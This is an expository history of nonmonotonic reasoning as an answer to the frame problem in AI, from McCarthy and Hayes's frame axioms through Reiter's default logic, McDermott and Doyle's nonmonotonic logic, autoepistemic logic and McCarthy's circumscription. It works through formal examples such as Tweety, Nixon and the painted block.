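# Circumscription, default logic and nonmonotonic logic as answers to the frame problem

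## From frame axioms to default rules, 1969 to 1979

The frame problem is a difficulty in describing change with formal logic. Anyone who describes an action must state what it leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, or nobody can prove that everything else stayed the same. The list of unchanged things is usually far longer than the list of changes. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted to build reasoning programs on logic, named the problem in 1969. Over the next ten years, several researchers tried to replace the long list with a single general rule that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. Ordinary logic does not allow such a rule. Three formal systems that do allow one appeared in a single issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1980. They were McCarthy's circumscription, Raymond Reiter's default logic, and the nonmonotonic logic of Drew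 McDermott and Jon Doyle.

### The situation calculus and its frame axioms

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) considered a program that decides what to do by proving that a plan will reach its goal. They used a notation called the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so the axioms give only some facts about it. A fluent is a fact that can be true in one situation and false in another, such as "Alice is in the room". Holds(f, s) means that fluent f is true in situation s, and Result(e, s) is the situation after event e happens in s.

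Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, has an example about as small as they come. Alice is in a room, Bob is not, and Bob enters. In the notation above:

- Holds(In(Alice), S0)
- ¬Holds(In(Bob), S0)
- Holds(In(x), Result(Enter(x), s))

The last line is an effect axiom, which means that anyone who enters is in the room afterwards. If S1 is the new situation, Result(Enter(Bob), S0), then substituting Bob for x gives Holds(In(Bob), S1). But Holds(In(Alice), S1) does not follow. A sentence follows from a set of axioms only if it is true in every model of them, meaning every way of making them all true, and these axioms have a model in which Alice is no longer in the room after Bob enters. If Carol was outside at the start, the axioms don't prove that she is still outside either.

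The obvious patch is a frame axiom, a sentence saying that one particular action leaves one particular fluent unchanged:

Holds(In(Alice), s) ↔ Holds(In(Alice), Result(Enter(Bob), s))

McCarthy and Hayes came to this patch through a longer example, in which one person looks up another's number and dials it. They wrote down seven premises, including that the caller has a telephone and that the other person is at home, but still could not prove that a conversation would follow, because the axioms did not guarantee that the caller would still have the telephone after consulting the phone book. So they strengthened the axiom about looking up numbers to ensure that the caller kept the telephone and the other person stayed in the same place, and admitted that the addition was "quite ad hoc". Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, points out that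 it is not even very plausible, since the other person may go out while the caller is looking up the number.

The larger problem is how many frame axioms a realistic description needs. With five actions and ten fluents, where each action changes exactly one fluent, there are 50 pairs of action and fluent. Five need effect axioms, and the other 45 need frame axioms. Adding an eleventh fluent that none of the actions changes requires five more frame axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, again with one change per action, the description needs 99,900 frame axioms. McCarthy and Hayes put the general figure at mn for n actions and m fluents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* puts it at "almost" that many, since most actions leave most properties unchanged.

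These figures assume a separate axiom for each pair, but classical logic allows shorter formulations. Schubert credits Robert Kowalski with showing in 1979 that treating fluents as objects and quantifying over them lets a single sentence cover everything a given action leaves unchanged, which would reduce the 45 axioms to five. Schubert's own method, which builds on work by Andrew Haas, instead lists for each fluent the actions that could change it. Both methods require a list of exceptions in advance, and an exception discovered later contradicts the axioms. Researchers in the 1970s wanted shorter axioms, but they also wanted a rule that new information could override.

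### Inertia and monotonicity

The rule they wanted is now called the commonsense law of inertia, which says that a fluent keeps its value through an event unless there is reason to think otherwise. It is not clear who coined the phrase. McCarthy's computer files contain a message of 5 September 1985 from Vladimir Lifschitz ("VAL") with the abstract *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (1985), which gives the "Common Sense Law of Inertia" as "Generally, things remain as they were". The capitals and the lack of explanation suggest that the phrase may already have been in use. In the 1970s people called the rule the "STRIPS assumption", after a planning program described below.

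A note in the same file compares this law with inertia in physics. When a ball rolls off the end of a circular track, physics predicts that it will continue in a straight line. Someone who describes the ball as "moving in a circle" and applies the commonsense law will predict that it keeps curving. Someone who describes it as moving in a certain direction at a certain speed will get the right answer from the same law. The law's predictions therefore depend on which fluents are used to describe the world.

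Simply adding the law to the axioms does not work because standard logics are monotonic, as McCarthy (1980) explains in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, a section of his paper on circumscription. If a sentence q follows from a collection of sentences A, it also follows from any larger collection B that contains A. In symbols, if A ⊢ q and A ⊆ B, then B ⊢ q. A proof is a sequence of lines, each a premise, a logical axiom or a consequence of earlier lines, so a proof from A is also a proof from B. Likewise, if q is true in every model of A, it is true in every model of B, because every model of B is also a model of A.

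Now suppose that some clever extra axiom lets one prove that Alice is still in the room after Bob enters. Then news arrives that she climbed out of the window just as he came in. By monotonicity the old proof still stands, so the theory now says both that she is in the room and that she is not. One could write the exception into the axiom instead:

Holds(In(Alice), s) ∧ ¬Prevented(s) → Holds(In(Alice), Result(Enter(Bob), s))

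Here Prevented(s) means that something in s stops Alice from staying. The news about the window no longer causes a problem. But when there is no news, the axiom yields no conclusion, because using it requires first proving that nothing stopped her.

*On Reasoning by Default* (Reiter, 1978) shows the same problem with birds. The rule "Birds that are not penguins, not ostriches and so on can fly" is consistent, but it can't be used to conclude that Tweety can fly if all we know is that she is a bird, because we can't prove that she is not a penguin. The problem comes from the word "known" in "unless something is known to prevent it". Whether Alice left is a fact about the room, but whether she is known to have left depends on the premises and can change when one is added. A logic that accounts for this must be nonmonotonic, which means that adding a premise can remove a conclusion.

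### What can go wrong with a telephone call

McCarthy and Hayes also worried about the axioms in their telephone example, according to which looking up a number and dialling it leads to a conversation. But someone may have torn out the page or inked out the number, the caller may be blind, the telephone company may have printed the wrong entry, or the line may be down. They listed seven such mishaps and remarked that the list could go on indefinitely.

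The impossibility of listing all the conditions an action needs to succeed became known as the qualification problem. It differs from the frame problem, which concerns what an action leaves unchanged, but the two are easy to confuse because "normally" seems to solve both. Frame axioms, by contrast, could in principle all be written out for a fixed set of actions and fluents, though doing so would be tedious.

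Much of the early work dealt with qualifications. In his history *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, Sandewall (2008) describes an operator called "unless" that he devised in 1967. It replaced "not" for exceptional circumstances that one can usually ignore, such as the ceiling falling down. His reports on that work do not mention the frame problem.

### Normally, thnot and Unless

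McCarthy and Hayes also introduced new operators to handle the seven mishaps, and added only one sentence saying that many frame problems "might be handled in a similar way". They treated a proof as a growing list of sentences and allowed some steps to refer to the whole list so far. If a sentence Φ is consistent with the list, one may add consistent(Φ). From normally(Φ) and consistent(Φ), one may then infer probably(Φ). If Φ follows from several sentences, then probably(Φ) follows from those sentences with "probably" in front of each. In the telephone example, the axiom is that if the other person is at home, dialling normally leads to a conversation. One can then infer that it probably will, provided nothing in the list indicates that the telephone system is broken.

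McCarthy and Hayes saw problems with their rules. No general procedure can decide whether a sentence is consistent with a list of others, so the rule for "consistent" is not computable. The rules can also yield both probably(Φ) and probably(¬Φ), and hence probably(false), which they thought should prompt a search for the contradiction. They warned that the ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless".

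The scheme keeps "probably" attached to the conclusion, so a reader can tell a guess from a proved fact. This feature should have lasted longer than it did. Sandewall recalls road-safety experts in the late 1980s who said that many accidents happen when a driver makes a plausible but wrong guess about the situation. In this notation, that is normally(Φ) together with ¬Φ, which is hard to write in a formalism that drops the label.

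Programmers meanwhile got the effect of inertia without any logic. STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at the research institute SRI to plan for the robot Shakey, kept a description of the robot's surroundings and gave each action a list of sentences to add and a list to delete. Any sentence on neither list stayed. For Bob's entrance, the program would delete "Bob is outside", add "Bob is in the room" and leave the sentence about Alice unchanged. This makes the 45 frame axioms unnecessary. However, the persistence comes from the way the program updates its description. No sentence states it, so nothing in the description can be used to argue for or against it. Sandewall writes that logicians took STRIPS as a challenge to do the same within logic.

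The operator thnot was closer to a logical rule. It was part of PLANNER, Carl Hewitt's programming language for proving theorems and updating a robot's model of the world. Terry Winograd contributed it, and it entered the language's manual in 1970. The goal thnot(x) succeeds if the attempt to prove x fails, and fails if the attempt succeeds. Hewitt thought little of it and regarded another PLANNER primitive, a conditional, as more fundamental. But others noticed that "succeed if you cannot prove otherwise" was just what a default needs. Its weakness as logic is that its meaning depends on a search procedure, which may miss a proof that exists or never stop.

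At a workshop in 1971 Sandewall put the idea into first-order logic, with rules of the form

A, Unless B => C

If A has been proved and B cannot be proved, conclude C. He applied this directly to the frame problem, with a predicate ENDS for fluents that stop holding. In the notation used here, his frame rule reads:

Holds(f, s), Unless ENDS(f, Result(e, s)) => Holds(f, Result(e, s))

This one rule replaces the frame axioms for facts that hold. One then has to state only what each action ends, and can reason further about ENDS itself. Sandewall's examples include "If x ends being alive, then x ends being a friend of y", and a rule that whatever x supports moves when x moves. He considered this an advantage over STRIPS because one can follow such knock-on effects to any depth. The drawback was that the new rule dropped the "probably" label.

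Sandewall also saw that such rules can support rival sets of conclusions. Take the fact A and two rules:

- A, Unless B => C
- A, Unless C => B

Applying the rule for C first yields C, because B has no proof, and C then blocks the rule for B. Applying the rule for B first yields B instead, which blocks C. Both outcomes are consistent with the rules, which provide no basis for choosing between them. Sandewall suggested ranking the rules by priority.

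### Reiter's survey and Kramosil's objection

By 1978 Reiter could show that defaults were everywhere in AI, often hidden in program code. An airline system uses Palo Alto as a traveller's home town if it cannot find another. A reader who finds no direct flight from Vancouver to New York in a timetable concludes that there is none, and listing every pair of cities without a direct flight would be impractical. Birds fly unless they are penguins. Prolog, a programming language based on logic, treats "not" much as PLANNER treats thnot. Reiter expressed all of these, and Sandewall's frame rule, with one operator meaning "cannot be deduced from what is known". Sandewall's rule tested whether one could prove that the fluent ends, but Reiter's version tested whether one could prove that it is false afterwards.

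Reiter also described problems with default rules. A single default can make a theory inconsistent. If the rule is "unless A, conclude B" and the only known fact is ¬B, then A has no proof, so B follows and contradicts ¬B. Reiter called Sandewall's rival conclusions "clearly unacceptable" and held that a proper theory should yield the same theorems whatever the order of derivation. New information can also force a program to withdraw conclusions it drew by default. If a travel program plans a whole trip on the assumption that the traveller starts in Palo Alto, and then learns that the starting point is Los Angeles, it must find and undo only the parts of the plan that depended on that assumption. And since no algorithm can establish in general that a sentence has no proof, there may be no way to tell whether a given default applies.

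Kramosil (1975) had already argued that rules that apply when something is not provable could not work, in *A Note on Deduction Rules with Negative Premises*, a paper for that year's international AI conference in Tbilisi. As Reiter reports the argument, any theory with such rules is either meaningless or has exactly the theorems it would have without them. Sandewall's history describes it as a claim that no meaningful semantics was possible, in effect because these systems are not monotonic. If Kramosil was right, the frame rule could not add any trustworthy conclusions.

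Reiter replied that Kramosil's proof rested on an incorrect definition of "theorem". This answers the proof but does not supply the correct definition, and Reiter conceded that how to characterize the theorems remained an open problem.

The difficulty is in defining "Unless". If "B cannot be proved" means that B does not follow from the known facts by classical logic alone, then both rules in Sandewall's example apply, and the theory includes both B and C, each because the other has no proof. If a proof may also use the Unless rules, then which rules apply depends on what is provable, which in turn depends on which rules apply. The frame rule had no exact meaning until someone could define "Unless" in a way that handled this circularity.

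## Reiter's default logic and McDermott and Doyle's nonmonotonic logic, 1980

Reiter's default logic and McDermott and Doyle's nonmonotonic logic gave "Unless" an exact meaning but kept the circularity. In both systems, one guesses the complete set of conclusions, uses the guess to decide which rules apply, and accepts it only if those rules produce the same set.

### Default rules and extensions

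Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, presented his system in a technical report that became his article in the 1980 journal issue. A default theory has two parts: a set of facts, which are ordinary first-order sentences, and a set of defaults, which are rules of the form

A : B / C

In a default rule A : B / C, A is the prerequisite, B the justification and C the conclusion. Someone who believes A may conclude C if B is consistent with their beliefs. The rule for birds is Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x). A default can have several justifications, and it can lack a prerequisite, in which case nothing comes before the colon.

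B must be consistent with the final set of beliefs, including those that come from defaults, which brings back the circularity of "Unless". Checking B only against the beliefs derived so far is not enough, because a later step may contradict a justification that an earlier step relied on.

Reiter's solution was a test for any proposed set of beliefs E. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Discard every default whose justification contradicts E.
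2. Treat the remaining defaults as ordinary rules of inference, "from A, infer C".
3. Starting from the facts, derive everything that classical logic and these rules allow. Call the result Γ(E).
4. If Γ(E) = E, then E is an extension, meaning a set of beliefs that the theory supports.

An extension is therefore a fixed point of Γ, a set E for which Γ(E) = E. Lifschitz points out that enlarging E can shrink Γ(E) but never enlarge it, because a larger set may contradict more justifications and so leave fewer rules that can be applied.

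Defining an extension as a smallest set that contains the facts and obeys all the defaults would admit sets that the theory does not support. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, give the example of a theory with no facts and the single default : a / b. The logical consequences of ¬a form such a smallest set. They contradict the justification a, so the default does not apply, and no smaller set obeys the default. Yet nothing in the theory supports ¬a. Reiter's test rejects this set because step 3 starts from the facts and never reaches ¬a.

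The standard example of conflicting defaults concerns Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. It goes back to Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, where the man's name is John. The theory is:

- Quaker(Nixon)
- Republican(Nixon)
- Quaker(x) : Pacifist(x) / Pacifist(x)
- Republican(x) : ¬Pacifist(x) / ¬Pacifist(x)

Reiter proved that every extension consists of the consequences of the facts together with the conclusions of some of the defaults, so with two defaults there are only four candidates to test.

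| Candidate E | Defaults left after step 1 | Γ(E) | Extension? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts only | Both | Contradictory, so it contains every sentence | No |
| Facts and Pacifist(Nixon) | Quaker rule | Same as E | Yes |
| Facts and ¬Pacifist(Nixon) | Republican rule | Same as E | Yes |
| Facts and both conclusions | Neither | Facts only | No |

In 1978 Reiter had called rival sets of conclusions unacceptable, but in default logic each extension is an acceptable set of beliefs. Sandewall's pair of "Unless" rules has two extensions, as does the Nixon example. Two common ways to draw conclusions from several extensions are skeptical reasoning, which accepts only the sentences in all of them, and credulous reasoning, which accepts any sentence in at least one. Skeptical reasoning leaves open whether Nixon is a pacifist.

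Some theories have no extension. One example is the default : p / ¬p with no facts. If E does not contain ¬p, then p is consistent with E, so the default applies and Γ(E) contains ¬p. If E does contain ¬p, the default does not apply, and Γ(E) contains only logical truths. Either way, Γ(E) differs from E, so E is not an extension. The theory in Reiter's survey that combines "unless A, conclude B" with the known fact ¬B also has no extension, so although it no longer yields a contradiction, it yields no acceptable set of beliefs.

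### Normal defaults

A default is normal if its justification and conclusion are the same, as in A : B / B. The bird rule and both Nixon rules are normal, while : p / ¬p is not. Reiter proved that every theory with only normal defaults has an extension.

One can build an extension step by step, starting with the consequences of the facts. Each step takes a normal default whose prerequisite is in the set and whose conclusion is consistent with the set but not yet in it, and adds that conclusion and its consequences. This works because applying a normal default adds its justification to the set, and every step keeps the set consistent, so no later step can contradict that justification. In the Nixon theory, whichever default one applies first blocks the other.

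Reiter also proved that when normal defaults are added to a normal theory, each old extension is contained in some extension of the enlarged theory, a property called semi-monotonicity. New facts can still remove conclusions, as when one learns that Tweety is a penguin. Semi-monotonicity lets one prove a conclusion using only the defaults relevant to it. In an unrestricted theory, one may have to examine every default, because a single rule like : p / ¬p can leave the theory without an extension.

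Even normal defaults require a consistency check, which no algorithm can always carry out in first-order logic. A sentence can therefore follow from a default theory even though no algorithm can establish that it does. In propositional logic, which has no variables or quantifiers, the problem is decidable but hard. Brewka and colleagues note that even a program that could settle any classical inference in one step would have to search for the right combination of defaults, and no known algorithm does this in polynomial time.

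Reiter and Criscuolo suggested accepting a default conclusion if it is probably consistent with the facts, without proving that it is. Suppose a program stores its facts as a network, with links from Tweety to "bird" and from "penguin" to "does not fly". To check whether "Tweety flies" is consistent with the facts, it follows the links from Tweety for a limited distance. If it does not reach "does not fly", it assumes that she flies. The program checks facts about penguins, ostriches or dead birds only if something known about Tweety leads to them, but it may miss a contradiction beyond the distance it searches.

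### The frame default

Reiter applied the same kind of rule to change. In the notation used here, his frame default is

Holds(f, s) : Holds(f, Result(e, s)) / Holds(f, Result(e, s))

A normal default lets us conclude that a fluent that holds before an event also holds afterwards, if it is consistent to suppose so. In his 1978 survey, Reiter had described an earlier version, which had no prerequisite, as a formal statement of the "STRIPS assumption". His example was a cube that stays in place while someone paints a box, but the rule would also have allowed the conclusion that the cube was somewhere it had never been, provided nothing ruled that out. The prerequisite Holds(f, s) prevents this by requiring that the fluent hold before the event.

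Suppose that a red block B is on the table in situation S0 and someone paints it blue. Let S1 be Result(Paint(B, Blue), S0). The facts are:

- Holds(On(B, Table), S0)
- Holds(Colour(B, Red), S0)
- Holds(Colour(x, c), Result(Paint(x, c), s))
- No block has two colours in the same situation, and red and blue are different colours.

For the block's position, the prerequisite is the first fact. Nothing in the theory implies that the block has left the table, so the justification Holds(On(B, Table), S1) is consistent, and the default yields it as a conclusion. For the block's colour, the prerequisite Holds(Colour(B, Red), S0) is also available, but the effect axiom implies that the block is blue in S1. It therefore cannot be red, and the default does not apply.

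The same default covers every other object, fluent and event, so it does the work of all 45 frame axioms in the earlier example for fluents that hold. For fluents that do not hold, such as Carol's being in the room, Lifschitz adds a mirror-image default:

¬Holds(f, s) : ¬Holds(f, Result(e, s)) / ¬Holds(f, Result(e, s))

Reiter did not test his default on any detailed description of a changing world. Lifschitz writes that in 1980 one could say only that it looked promising.

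### Defaults that interact

In his 1980 article, Reiter wrote that he knew of no naturally occurring default outside the normal form. If that were right, the guarantees for normal theories would cover everything he wanted to express, including inertia. By August of that year, he and Criscuolo had found that the claim holds only when each default is considered separately.

One of their examples has two defaults: high school dropouts are typically adults, and adults are typically employed. Written as normal defaults, these lead from "John is a dropout" to "John is employed". Reiter and Criscuolo thought that one should draw no conclusion about his employment. They changed the second rule to

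Adult(x) : Employed(x) ∧ ¬Dropout(x) / Employed(x)

If John is a known dropout, the justification is false and the rule does not apply. They changed the Quaker and Republican rules in the same way, adding to each justification the condition that the person does not belong to the other group. Neither rule then applies to Nixon, so the theory has a single extension, which leaves his views open. They called such defaults semi-normal because the justification contains the conclusion and a further condition.

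This change gives up both of Reiter's guarantees. Semi-normal theories need not have extensions, and adding a default can destroy an existing extension. For example, a theory whose only default is : a ∧ b / b has one extension, which contains b. With the default : ¬a / ¬a added, the only extension contains ¬a and not b. Reiter and Criscuolo concluded that anyone who adds a default must check how it interacts with all the others. This is awkward for the frame default, which applies to every fluent and event and can therefore interact with itself. Some later solutions to the frame problem do use non-normal versions of it.

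### The operator M

In *Non-Monotonic Logic I* (1978), the report version of their 1980 article, McDermott and Doyle wanted a logic for programs that act on incomplete information and must revise their predictions. Doyle had already built a truth maintenance system, a program that records the reasons for the statements another program accepts. A reason can list statements that must be currently accepted ("in") and statements that must not be ("out").

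In Reiter's travel example, "the trip starts in Palo Alto" can be in (believed) as long as "the trip starts somewhere else" is out (not believed). When the second statement becomes in, the first becomes out, and the truth maintenance system uses the recorded reasons to find the parts of the plan that depended on the first.

McDermott and Doyle expressed the dependence on "out" statements with an operator M, where Mp means that p is consistent with what one believes. The rule about birds becomes an ordinary sentence:

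Bird(x) ∧ M Flies(x) → Flies(x)

In Reiter's system the consistency condition appears only inside a default. In theirs, one can negate M Flies(x), combine it with other sentences and derive consequences from it. The law of inertia is then

Holds(f, s) ∧ M Holds(f, Result(e, s)) → Holds(f, Result(e, s))

To say when Mp is available, McDermott and Doyle also used a fixed point. If A is the set of premises and Th(X) is the set of classical consequences of X, an acceptable set of beliefs T satisfies

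T = Th(A ∪ {Mq : ¬q ∉ T})

A fixed point T consists of everything that follows from the premises together with Mq for every q whose negation is not in T. A theorem is a sentence that belongs to every fixed point. If there is no fixed point, every sentence counts as a theorem. This happens with the premise Mp → ¬p, the counterpart of Reiter's default : p / ¬p.

In the painted block example, T does not contain "B is not on the table in S1", so it contains M Holds(On(B, Table), S1), and inertia implies that B is still on the table. T does contain "B is not red in S1", so the equation does not supply the corresponding M sentence for the block's colour. The result is the same as in default logic.

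M does not fully capture the meaning McDermott and Doyle intended. The equation adds Mp when ¬p is absent, but it does not add ¬Mp when ¬p is present. Classical logic has no rule connecting Mp to p, so a theory can contain both Mp and ¬p without contradiction, although together they mean that p is consistent with one's beliefs and that one believes p to be false.

This has practical consequences. Suppose the premises are "if it is consistent that the road is clear, the bus is on time" and "the bus is not on time":

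- M Clear → OnTime
- ¬OnTime

Classical logic gives ¬M Clear, but ¬Clear does not follow from it. Because ¬Clear is not derivable, the equation adds M Clear, which contradicts ¬M Clear, so the theory has no fixed point. The law of inertia largely avoids this problem because the sentence after M is also the law's conclusion. If we learn that the conclusion is false, its negation is already in T, and the equation does not add the M sentence.

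### From possibility to belief

In a repair published in 1982, McDermott borrowed laws for M from modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. Let Lp abbreviate ¬M¬p, so that Lp means roughly "p is believed". McDermott considered three standard modal systems, T, S4 and S5. All three include the law Lp → p and a rule for inferring Lp after deriving p. S4 adds Lp → LLp, and S5 adds ¬Lp → L¬Lp to S4.

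With these laws, one can now infer L¬p from ¬p. Since L¬p is equivalent to ¬Mp, Mp and ¬p contradict each other. In the bus example, ¬M Clear is equivalent to L¬Clear, and Lp → p then gives ¬Clear, which means the road was not clear.

The nonmonotonic version of S5 has exactly the same theorems as ordinary, monotonic S5, even though S5 looks like the natural choice for reasoning about one's own beliefs. Its appeal is that someone who does not believe p can notice that. The two versions have the same theorems because beliefs can support themselves. Suppose a consistent set T contains p and Lp. Since ¬Lp is not in T, the equation adds MLp. In S5, MLp implies Lp, and Lp implies p. So p can be in T with no support other than its own membership in T.

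For Tweety, one fixed point contains "Tweety flies" and another contains "Tweety does not fly", although nothing in the premises suggests the latter. Theorems must belong to all fixed points, so the default conclusion that Tweety flies is not a theorem. More generally, according to Brewka and colleagues, if one allows every introspective set of beliefs that contains the premises, the sentences these sets all share are just the S5 consequences of the premises. The versions based on T and S4 do not collapse in this way.

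Moore (1985), in *Semantical considerations on nonmonotonic logic*, traced the problem to the law Lp → p, which suits knowledge but not belief, because a person can believe something false. He reconstructed nonmonotonic logic as a description of an ideally rational agent reasoning about its own beliefs, and called the result autoepistemic logic. In a project report from the same year, *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, he introduced the subject with an old puzzle. It is perfectly reasonable to say "P is true, but he doesn't believe P", but very odd to say "P is true, but I don't believe P".

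In autoepistemic logic, Lp is true exactly when p is among the agent's beliefs. The fixed-point equation becomes

T = Th(A ∪ {Lq : q ∈ T} ∪ {¬Lq : q ∉ T})

The sentences ¬Lq serve the same purpose as McDermott and Doyle's M sentences, and the sentences Lq are new. If T contains ¬p, it also contains L¬p, which contradicts Mp. This removes the original defect without making Lp → p a law, so beliefs can no longer support themselves in the way that made S5 collapse.

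Moore also distinguished two similar kinds of reasoning. In his example of the first, he believes he has no older brother because he would know if he had one. This conclusion can be wrong only if a premise is wrong, for instance if his parents kept a brother secret from him. In the second kind, we conclude that Tweety flies because most birds do, and this can be false even if every premise is true. Moore argued that McDermott and Doyle's logic deals with the first kind.

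Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński extend the argument to Reiter's logic in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*. "Most A's are B's" can be true when 95% of them are, but "if x is an A and nothing known rules out its being a B, then x is a B" is false if there is even one unknown exception. Default logic formalizes the second statement, and they argue that this explains several of its odd results. In the Nixon theory, one knows in advance that at least one of the two rules fails for him, so they think it more rational to apply neither.

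Default logic can also fail to yield sensible guesses. Suppose most Swedes are blond, most Japanese people have black hair, and Boris is either Swedish or Japanese. It seems reasonable to guess that his hair is blond or black. But neither default applies, because one cannot derive which of the two nationalities he has.

Denecker and colleagues nevertheless consider default logic a better formalization of Moore's ideas than Moore's own logic. One simple example favours default logic. If the only premise is Lp → p, autoepistemic logic allows a set of beliefs that includes p only because the agent believes it. The corresponding default, with prerequisite p, conclusion p and no justification, has only one extension, without p, because Reiter's test starts from the facts.

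Inertia can be an inference from a complete list of effects or a guess about what usually happens. In the block example, the axioms list everything that painting does, so it is reasonable to say that if painting moved the block, the axioms would include that effect. In a real room, Alice can slip out unnoticed, so the belief that she is still there is a guess, though usually a correct one. The frame default has the same form in both cases.

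## McCarthy's circumscription, 1977 to 1986

Reiter added a new kind of rule to classical logic, and McDermott and Doyle added a new operator. McCarthy kept classical logic unchanged and looked for premises to add to the facts. His method, circumscription, assumes that a chosen predicate, such as "is a block" or "prevents the move", applies only to the things the facts require it to.

### The missionaries and cannibals puzzle

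In *Circumscription*, his article in the 1980 journal issue, McCarthy introduced the idea with a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat them. Saul Amarel had reduced the puzzle to triples that count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The start is 331, the goal is 000, and one solution takes eleven crossings, beginning 331, 220, 321.

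McCarthy asked what justifies the step from the English text to these triples. He imagined giving the puzzle to a man who proposes going half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, he answers that it doesn't exclude one either. If we exclude bridges, he proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. If we give up and tell him the solution, he objects that the boat may leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster may swallow it.

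We could add to the puzzle that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat. McCarthy thought this would be cheating, because people solve the puzzle without these additions. He wanted a general form of reasoning that would let us conclude from the original text that there is no bridge, and withdraw that conclusion if a bridge were added to the story.

Assuming that nothing exists except what the puzzle mentions would go too far, because it would also rule out the oars. McCarthy instead stated that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and then assumed that as few things as possible prevent it. A lack of oars would prevent it, but nothing in the puzzle implies that the oars are missing. The drawback is that the theory must treat "something wrong with the boat" as an object. McCarthy challenged anyone who disliked such objects to express "Besides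 leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" without them.

The conclusion that there is no bridge is still a guess. By convention, a puzzle includes everything relevant, but someone who met these six people at a real river should treat the conclusion as a hypothesis. McCarthy therefore called circumscription a rule of conjecture.

### The 1980 schema

Let Facts(P) be a sentence that states everything we are taking into account, including some facts about a predicate P. Let Facts(Φ) be the same sentence with Φ in place of P throughout. The circumscription of P is

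Facts(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

This is a schema, a pattern that gives one axiom for each formula we substitute for Φ. Its parts have the following meanings:

- Facts(Φ) means that Φ fits everything we know about P.
- ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) means that Φ applies only to things that P applies to.
- ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x)) means that P applies only to things that Φ applies to.

In other words, if a predicate at least as narrow as P fits the facts, then P is no broader than that predicate.

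Suppose the facts are Block(A) ∧ Block(B) ∧ Block(C). To show that these are the only blocks, let Φ(x) be x = A ∨ x = B ∨ x = C. Then Facts(Φ) is trivially true, since A, B and C are each identical to one of the three. The second condition is also true, because all three are blocks. The schema therefore gives

∀x(Block(x) → x = A ∨ x = B ∨ x = C)

Every step of this proof is classical. But if we learn that D is a block, the schema changes, because Facts(Φ) now includes Φ(D). We cannot prove the new Facts(Φ) without showing that D is another name for A, B or C, so the conclusion no longer follows.

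If we know only that A is a block or B is a block, we can use the schema to prove that one of them is the only block, but not which. Without the second condition, we could prove that nothing but A is a block by letting Φ(x) be x = A, and that nothing but B is a block by letting Φ(x) be x = B. If A and B are different, it would follow that there are no blocks, which contradicts the facts. McCarthy added the condition in 1979 at the suggestion of Ashok Chandra and Patrick Hayes.

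Circumscribing "natural number" gives the principle of induction if the facts are that 0 is a natural number and that the successor of a natural number is one too. An earlier version of circumscription, which McCarthy described in 1977, minimized the set of all objects instead of one predicate. In his 1980 article, he called this domain circumscription and showed that it is a special case of predicate circumscription.

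### Minimal models

Circumscription can also be described in terms of models. Two models of the facts can be compared if they have the same objects and agree on every predicate except P. One is smaller than the other if P applies in it to only some of the things P applies to in the other. A model is minimal in P if no model of the facts is smaller. In the three-block example, a model in which the table also counts as a block is not minimal, because the facts remain true if the table is not counted as a block.

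McCarthy proved that every instance of the schema is true in every model that is minimal in P. The method is therefore sound, in that anything provable by circumscription is true in all minimal models. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some minimal model a formula Φ satisfies the left side of the schema but not the right. Then Φ fits the facts and applies to only some of the things that P applies to. Letting P apply to just those things gives a smaller model, which contradicts the assumption that the original model was minimal.

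Circumscription cannot prove every sentence that is true in all minimal models. McCarthy pointed out in his 1977 lecture, *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, that the ordinary natural numbers are the minimal model of Peano's axioms, and that by Gödel's theorem some truths about them have no proof. Some theories also have no minimal model. In a set of supplementary notes, *More on Non-Monotonic Reasoning*, McCarthy (1980) gives the example of an axiom stating that for every number there is a larger one that satisfies P. P must then apply to infinitely many numbers, but the axiom stays true if we remove any one of them, so no choice is minimal. Circumscribing P then leads to a contradiction.

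### From "prevents" to persistence

In 1980 McCarthy was mainly interested in the qualification problem. His main example of action has an axiom that moving x onto y succeeds unless something prevents it. With e short for the event Move(x, y), the axiom is

¬∃z Prevents(z, e, s) → On(x, y, Result(e, s))

Further axioms describe three obstacles: one of the two things is not a block, one of them has something on top of it, or x is too heavy. A program shows that it can move A onto C by circumscribing Prevents and choosing a Φ that applies to nothing. This Φ fits the facts only if none of the three obstacles is present, so the program must show that A and C are blocks with clear tops and that A is not too heavy. It can use circumscription for some of this too. For example, if the only stated fact about On is that A is on B, circumscribing On shows that nothing is on A or C.

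McCarthy mentioned persistence only briefly, at the end of this example. He wrote that circumscription "may also be convenient" for saying that everything stays where it was unless one can prove that it moves. He added that an ordinary axiom would do in a simple blocks world, but that circumscription might work better if some blocks are attached to others.

In the 1977 lecture, McCarthy suggested that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem, since a block stays where it is unless something moves it, but he admitted he had not fully worked out the reduction. An unpublished note in his files, *The Frame Problem Considered as a Circumscription Problem* (1978), starts from the axiom that a block moved to p is on p afterwards. Circumscribing "changes position" then gives the frame axiom that all other blocks stay where they are. The derivation works, but McCarthy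 wrote that it was "not clear what general principle is being appealed to".

Four years later, in *Notes on Axiomatizing the Blocks World Relying on Circumscription*, McCarthy (1982) stated a general law that a persistent fluent that holds before a successful event also holds afterwards, unless the event changes it. But showing that a program can put C on A and then B on C required separate circumscriptions of the predicates for being at a place, preventing an action, being too heavy and changing a fluent. McCarthy admitted to "some wishful thinking" about how a program would determine which circumscriptions to perform.

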